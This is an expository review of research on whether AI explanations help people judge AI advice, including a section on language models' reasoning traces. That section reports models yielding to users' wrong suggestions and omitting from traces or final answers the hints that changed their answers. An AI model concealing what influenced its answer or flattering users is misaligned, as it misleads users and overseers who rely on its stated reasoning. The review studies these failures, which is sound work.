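| Right recommendations out of 100 | Score without explanations | Score with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 + 12 = 66 | 57 + 4 = 61 |
| 80 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 76 + 2 = 78 |
| 90 | 81 + 3 = 84 | 85.5 + 1 = 86.5 |

With the most accurate AI, the explanations make the officer worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They still seem to work because her score rises, but it rises only because she agrees more often with an AI that is nearly always right.

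In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected eight published results in which people did better with an AI and explanations of its output than they did alone. In all eight, the AI did better still without the people. In one study, people working alone judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. With the AI's help they reached 75%, but the AI alone reached 87%.

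People are usually kept involved in the hope of *synergy*, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. To give synergy a fair chance, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written justification for the logic questions.

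In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on the results people achieved with the confidence figure. The explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, as they did for the loan officer.

A pilot study suggested that people were less likely to follow wrong advice when the program highlighted words supporting the opposite answer as well as its own. When it highlighted only the words supporting its own answer, a reader might see a cheerful first sentence and never reach the complaint at the end. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues therefore had the program explain both answers whenever it was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

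### Seeing the whole model

Highlighted words show only part of what a model does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see all of it. The four experiments involved 3,800 people and used a model as simple as the loan formula. The model predicted New York apartment prices by multiplying each factor by a fixed amount and adding up the results.

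Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two factors (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, including those two. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so nearly any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-factor formula understood the model in the sense that they were the best at guessing what it would predict. But when they estimated apartment prices themselves, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-factor version. This was true even in the first experiment, where they said they were more confident in the model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

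The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula had enough information to notice this error, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who could not see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

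Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were paying too much attention to the formula to notice when an apartment was unusual. Two further experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before hearing about the model, those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When participants were told on screen that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People who saw the formula could therefore still catch its mistakes if something else drew their attention to them.

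### Guessing the AI's answer and making a decision

If researchers had tested the apartment model only by asking people to guess its predictions, they would have called the two-factor formula a success. Such tests are common because they cost little money. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the results of a guessing test with those of a real decision.

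Both tasks used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. In the guessing test, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, another group decided for themselves whether the meals exceeded that share of fat, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

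In the guessing test, 62% of people preferred the similar photographs, while 63% of people making decisions preferred the list of ingredients. A designer who relied on the guessing test would therefore have chosen the explanation that most people making decisions liked less. But choosing the ingredients because users preferred them would also have been a mistake, because when the AI was wrong, people making decisions were right only 48% of the time with the ingredients, compared with 63% with the photographs. When the AI was right, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

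Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ in how much effort they require. People have to study the explanation to guess an AI's answer, but they can ignore it when judging a meal. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Most preferred the photographs, as in the guessing test, perhaps because talking made them think harder. If so, asking people to think aloud, a standard way of studying how they use explanations, also changes how they use them.

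Explanations raised overall accuracy in the decision task from 68% with a bare recommendation to 74%, slightly below the AI's own 75%. People without any AI got only 46% of these yes-or-no questions right, so they knew too little about the fat in meals to contribute much.

### Making people think first

If people ignore explanations because thinking takes effort, designers could try to make them think. Doctors already use checklists and enforced pauses to do this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing it on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison group saw the suggestion and its explanation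 immediately. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Explanation immediately | Obstacle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who faced them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The obstacles also did not improve accuracy across all meals. Since they helped people when the AI was wrong, they must have made people slightly less accurate when it was right. Judging from the figures, accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. An obstacle may therefore be worthwhile where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

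The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The obstacles also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often people got the whole task right, including the best replacement, when the AI was wrong. The obstacles raised this rate from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

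The figures for copying the AI may include people who would have given the same wrong answer without it. Researchers can check this by asking for a decision before the advice and another after it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used two measures that depend on both decisions. If an officer is wrong at first in 20 cases in which the AI is right, and changes her mind in 15 of them, her appropriate reliance on the AI is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. If she is right at first in 10 cases in which the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in 6, her appropriate reliance on herself is 60%. An explanation that only made her more willing to follow the AI would raise the first figure and lower the second, while one that helped her judge the advice would raise both.

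Casolin and colleagues tested explanations based on features, examples or both with 274 people. None produced better reliance than the AI's advice alone, and people who saw examples were more likely to rely on wrong advice. In the meals experiment, by contrast, examples in the form of similar photographs helped people catch mistakes. Some studies measure reliance by asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues used the same step to make people think, so these studies may understate how readily people accept advice that appears immediately.

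### Making answers cheap to check

An alternative to using obstacles to make careless agreement harder is to make careful checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by it. They thought that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because using them took about as much effort as doing the task. One of their examples is the study by Bansal and colleagues, in which reading a written justification took about as much effort as working out the answer.

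Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers. Participants had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, which matches the earlier disappointing results. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last study, explanations were worth more money to people in harder mazes and when they were easier to understand.

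The effect of pay matters when interpreting other studies. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, paid a flat fee, so participants earned nothing extra by noticing the third bathroom. A loan officer who is held responsible for bad loans has more reason to check, though she may have less time.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with computing problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. By contrast, highlighting the most influential words in a review shows what affected the model, but the reader still has to judge the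 review.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they performed just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted them, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of judgement. The pattern would be more convincing if someone had classified the explanations before running the experiments.

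On this account, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, an explanation can improve a decision without being faithful. A path that leads out of the maze is a good answer even if the AI found it in some other way. Fok and Weld limit this claim to decisions about individual cases.

Many decisions can't be verified in this way. No explanation can show a loan officer today whether an applicant will repay over the next five years, though she can check some of the facts behind a recommendation, such as the record of missed payments. Even in a maze, a person who sees that the drawn path crosses a wall knows only that this path is wrong, not whether another exists.

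### Factory workers and radiologists

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks online. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran two experiments with people doing tasks close to their own jobs. In the first, workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of electronic products for defects, each judging 200 images in 35 minutes. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and the AI's score for the image. A random half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI located the likely defect.

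In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on images with a problem and the accuracy on images without one.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
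| Accepted right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory experiment, heatmaps helped workers in the way explanations are supposed to. Workers who had them accepted more of the AI's good advice and rejected more of its bad advice, without taking longer. Almost three-quarters of them did better than the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

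The radiologists' improvement looks more like the loan officer's. They followed right advice more often but overruled wrong advice somewhat less often, and they improved overall because the AI was usually right. They scored slightly above the AI's 82.2%. Neither experiment included people working without AI, so neither can establish synergy.

Fok and Weld listed heatmaps on photographs among the explanations that do not allow checking. The factory workers could check them, probably because they had a picture of a faultless product beside the image. If the heatmap marked a missing component, they could look at the same spot in the other picture. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's chest without the lesion, and a shadow in the marked area may still be hard to interpret. Senoner and colleagues did not test whether the reference picture made the difference, and the two experiments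 differed in other ways too. But the comparison suggests that whether people can check an explanation depends on what else they can see, as well as on the kind of explanation.

### Combining the results

In a meta-analysis, researchers combine the results of many experiments statistically. Because some studies measure accuracy and others errors or quality, they first convert each result to a common scale. The usual one here is *Hedges' g*, which is the first group's average score minus the second's, divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the first group scored about 5 points higher, and a negative g means it did worse.

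*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI to people working alone, and also to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on tasks in which people sort cases into categories, and isolated the effect of adding explanations.

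| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone (Vaccaro and colleagues) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People with explained AI against people alone (Haag) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with explained AI against people with unexplained AI (Haag) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

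People clearly performed better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy, the combination's advantage over the better of the two, between experiments with and without explanations, or with and without confidence figures. They suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and confidence figures.

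The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In judging hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023, so if the pattern holds, a person's involvement now improves accuracy in fewer decisions.

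Haag's estimate measures the effect of explanations more directly. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.09 is an improvement of less than one point. Even that may be too high, because the weaker studies reported larger benefits. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted its result. These flaws included not saying how people were assigned to groups and dropping participants afterwards. The average g was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall estimate to 0.07, which is no longer distinguishable from zero.

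No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. The estimated effects were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Haag infers that the best type of explanation depends on the task.

In Haag's data, most of the variation between studies in this comparison came from five unusual results. This suggests that the average was near zero because the effect was small for most of the tasks tested so far, not because helpful and harmful explanations cancelled out. Haag measured only the accuracy of people's decisions and could not account for how accurate each AI was, because too few studies reported it. Some of the small gain may therefore come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right.

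### Learning whether the AI was right

People who never find out whether they were right have little chance to learn when to trust an AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. They found that only 10 gave participants *outcome feedback*, meaning the correct answer after each case. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

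Without feedback, explanations were associated with clearly negative synergy (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval of −0.18 to 0.48 means the true figure could be zero or negative. This estimate is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

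The combination might work because it can show people when the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI that lists the ingredients of a meal often mistakes beetroot for bacon. Someone who sees the list and then learns the right answer can discover this within a few meals, and will know to distrust the AI when there is something red on the plate. She may never notice the mistake without feedback, but feedback without the list would show her only that the AI was sometimes wrong, not when.

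But the comparison is correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback. People with and without feedback took part in different experiments, which may also have differed in task difficulty, AI accuracy or participants' skill. Any of these could have produced the difference. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes those factors less likely to be the cause, but it can't rule out factors nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues say that researchers need to vary feedback directly. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

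Haag's results cannot settle the matter, because Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after the task to help people learn. Most studies also report only average accuracy over a whole session, which combines people's accuracy at the start with their accuracy after any learning. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on each case, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

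If feedback turns out to be essential, the benefits will be limited to settings where people can get it. Factory workers can take a product apart to find out whether it was defective, but loan officers would have to wait years for feedback or practise on old loans, which include only applications that somebody approved.

### Whether participants had a fair chance

People sometimes accept wrong advice because they have no way to tell that it is wrong, though the word "overreliance" implies that they should have known better. If the loan officer's AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and nothing she can see distinguishes the 20 wrong recommendations from the rest, her best policy is to accept all 100. The usual measure would still count her acceptance of the 20 wrong ones as overreliance. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy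 behind it.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) makes this a general test of experimental design. Before researchers call a decision biased or flawed, they should be able to show that a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided. That participant would need to know the possible outcomes, how the researchers score each choice, and enough about how the AI's advice relates to the outcomes to calculate the odds. Researchers should compare decisions with the best choice given that information, not with what happened afterwards, just as someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

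They then examined 46 published studies of decisions made with AI. Of these, 39 had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Another four described their methods too vaguely to tell whether they had.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants learn that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that is on time. Nobody tells them how often flights are delayed. They see a figure for the AI's confidence, but the instructions don't make clear exactly what it measures.

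To see why the missing information matters, suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time ones.

| Late flights out of 100 | Delays predicted correctly | Delays predicted wrongly | Chance that a predicted delay happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 8 ÷ 26 = 31% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |

A participant deciding whether to book a flight knows only that the AI's delay predictions are 80% accurate. If only 10 flights in 100 are late, she should book even when the AI predicts a delay, but if 50 are late, she should follow the AI. The AI's accuracy is the same in both cases, so she has to guess how often flights are late. Researchers who then count how often she followed wrong predictions are partly measuring whether her guess matched the delay rate in their data.

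The experiments also rarely paid people by the same rule used to score their answers. Only seven of the 39 studies did, and at least 14 paid everyone the same regardless of performance. Since Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people check more carefully when they are paid for accuracy, some of the overreliance in this literature may reflect a sensible decision not to put in extra effort without extra pay.

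Most of the remedies take little effort. Researchers can tell participants how common each outcome is, or show them a set of past cases with the AI's predictions and the true answers. They can pay participants according to the same rule they use to score decisions, and compare scores with the best achievable score instead of with 100%. Feedback after each case would also help, though people need many cases to learn the odds that way. With these changes, researchers could begin to distinguish someone who misread an explanation from someone who understood it and still chose badly.

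The criticism applies more to claims about human failings than to comparisons between groups. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show which condition made people more accurate. So Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations didn't improve accuracy beyond what a confidence figure achieved holds for the tasks they tested. But it doesn't show that participants who accepted wrong advice were lazy or gullible, or that explanations would be equally unhelpful to people who knew how often the AI was wrong and in what kinds of cases.

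## Experiments on explanations written by language models

In most of the experiments so far, the explanations were highlighted words, heatmaps, similar cases or lists of factors. A language model can write a new, fluent explanation for every answer, as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, which reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers have tested whether traces mention what influenced the answer, using methods much like those psychologists applied to people's accounts of themselves fifty years ago.

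### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

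In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named things such as a detergent. Memorizing pairs meant to prompt a particular answer, such as Tide, doubled how often students gave it, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, instead giving reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

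Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain their own behaviour are really judging what could plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application in which five details varied, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and reported how much each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the application guessed what effect such details would have. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

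| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of women's reports with the real effects | Correlation of women's reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers also guessed correctly, since everyone knows that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. On the other three ratings, the women's reports were almost unrelated to the real effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. A person can therefore give an accurate report without having observed her own thinking.

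Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts a deeper objection, which the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised in 1978. The studies compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, so they could not establish what any one person was able to observe. In the word-pair study, about half the students who gave a target answer would have given it without the word pairs, so a student who credited his mother for his answer may have been right.

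K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later worked out when people's reports are reliable. People may be able to report the information they are using without knowing the process that turns it into a decision. Someone doing a sum aloud, for example, can report carrying the 1 but not how she remembered that 7 and 8 make 15.

### What reasoning traces leave out

Researchers test language models similarly. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning trace. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

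*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test had 498 questions and used six kinds of hint, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. A model's training predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was a user's suggestion, models acknowledged it in 54% of the cases where it changed the answer.

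These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. For users' suggestions, some of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A trace containing the remark "the user seems to prefer the cheaper option" passes only if it also includes the decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Across 15 models, the share of traces that met this standard varied with where the preference appeared and how directly it was stated.

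Some traces contain no sign of the influence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined 109 cases in which models from two older families reasoned in writing and then gave in to a user's wrong suggestion on a factual question. A keyword search flagged two traces, but neither referred to the suggestion. The search could have missed unusual wording, and a few stored traces were incomplete, but a user reading them would probably not have learned that the suggestion had affected the answer.

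A misleading cue can also shape the reasoning readers see. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) measured how likely a model was to give a planted wrong answer at successive points in its reasoning, using traces that never mentioned the cue. When the cue was misleading medical evidence, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through. When the cue simply suggested an answer, this happened nearly three-quarters of the way through, though models may also commit to an answer late without any cue. A doctor reading a trace shaped by false evidence would find several paragraphs of reasoning that seemed to reach the wrong diagnosis independently.

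### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The passers-by explained their choice after making it, but a model writes its trace before answering, and writing it can change the answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, one model in its final stage of training followed wrong suggestions on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered immediately, and on 1% when it reasoned first. On questions of fact, reasoning reduced the rate only from 96% to 65%. For arithmetic, then, the trace is more like a student's rough working than an explanation given afterwards. However, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

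Researchers can also avoid Smith and Miller's objection by running the same model on the same question with and without the hint, which shows whether the hint changed that particular answer. The equivalent test is impossible with a shopper, who would remember the first visit when shown the same stockings in a new order.

The people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies seem not to have known what had influenced them, whereas models sometimes mention an influence in the trace but leave it out of the answer. A keyword search by Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the gap may partly arise because answers are much shorter than traces and because a keyword search can count traces that mention the hint without acknowledging its influence. Either way, a user who sees only the answer gets less information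 than the model produced.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers has also been useful for studying models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove the choices. The original models, without this training, served as observers, and their guesses correlated 0.10 and −0.01. So the trained models' reports, unlike the women's, contained information that common sense could not supply.

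These reports may still not have come from observing the decision. Training could have given the models a stored fact about their own preferences, much as someone can know she is impatient because her friends have told her. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Psychologists had no way to check this condition in 1977, but researchers can look inside a model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) compared the parts of a network that contributed to making a choice with those that contributed to reporting the preference behind it. The overlap was significantly greater in models whose reports were accurate. They studied only models trained on one kind of decision, so the comparison is not yet a general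 test for honest explanations.

Lindsey tested whether models notice patterns inserted into their activations. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the models never reported a pattern in 100 trials without one. But models cannot reliably tell an inserted pattern from a change to the text they were given, so noticing one does not show that they observe their own states either.

### Readers who cannot check the answer

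Most users will read an explanation and decide whether to believe the answer without ever testing whether the explanation is faithful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied high school graduates who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

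There were five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different model, which had not solved the problems, wrote the arguments.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct | "False trust" |
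|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which lends some support to Miller's proposal to give people evidence for and against each option. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if they were all independent, a gap as large as that between 54.2% and 46.9% would arise by chance about three times in ten. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results.

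Their measure of false trust is also easy to misread, because it can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest when people saw no explanation. Out of 100 answers, half of them wrong, people who saw only the answer accepted about 30 right ones and 27 wrong ones, so their false trust was 27 ÷ 57, or 47%. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted 37 right ones and 29 wrong ones, so their false trust was 29 ÷ 66, or 44%. The second figure is lower because those people also accepted many more right answers.

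Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results fit this conclusion for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for traces. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. These figures suggest that the trace was at least as informative as the two-sided arguments, though the groups were too small to be sure.

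A more troubling result is that people were most satisfied with the explanations that had the least connection to how the AI reached its answers. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided arguments came from a model instructed to explain why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The traces may not be faithful, but R1 did produce them on the way to its answers.

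### Persuasive wording

A developer can ask a language model to make its explanations more or less persuasive, which is harder to do with a heatmap. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of persuasiveness on 320 people. Half judged whether a student would pass a course, and half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the facts of each case and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. Some people saw only this, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

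Marusich and colleagues had predicted that persuasion would make decisions worse, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme style had a smaller one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Much of the increase in agreement seems to have come from cases in which the AI was wrong.

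Extreme persuasion also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared. Of the 160 people who saw persuasive explanations, 37 did better than the AI, compared with 49 of the 160 who saw a neutral explanation or none. That difference could be due to chance.

Participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues had suggested that such feedback might be what makes explanations useful, but here explanations did not help even with feedback. This is some evidence against their suggestion, although 20 cases may be too few for people to learn when GPT-4o tended to be wrong.

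### Evidence beside the explanation

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used claims that people could check, unlike Palod and colleagues, who deliberately chose problems that people could not. The 208 participants saw eight claims of the kind fact-checkers investigate, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty, and half of its judgements were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each judgement on the same page. They then chose either to use the AI's judgement or to do more research.

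One group read an explanation of the judgement, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third read neither.

| | Explanation of the judgement | Explanation of the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right judgements | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong judgements | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the AI's judgements were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, and they suggest that the documents made up for differences between the explanations. Only three people never opened a document. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links, so putting the evidence on the same page may make people much more likely to open it.

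Explanations reduced how much evidence people read. That could be sensible, since a good summary makes the original less necessary, or it could reflect misplaced confidence. The results fit the first interpretation slightly better, because people who read less evidence were not significantly worse at spotting wrong judgements. Some participants also caught errors in the AI's logic by comparing the explanation with the documents.

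The experiment cannot show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. In a trial version, people had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore asked participants to choose between using the AI's judgement and doing more research. This made caution easy, because participants who chose more research did not have to do any. A journalist with a deadline might accept the AI's judgement more often than they did.

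People who open a document may still misjudge it. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to judge the sources' reliability from their style. Several found documents more credible when they contained statistics, regardless of who had compiled the figures.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers usually train language models to give correct answers or answers that people like, and neither goal ensures that an explanation will help its reader. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model directly on whether its explanations led people to the right decision. People had to decide whether a short text was written by a person or an AI.

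The experiment started with 2,260 Reddit posts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-5.4 summarized each post, then used the summary to write a new post of the same length. Three leading models then wrote explanations for some of the texts, each consisting of two to six hints beginning "Look for". The hints pointed to features of the text without giving a verdict.

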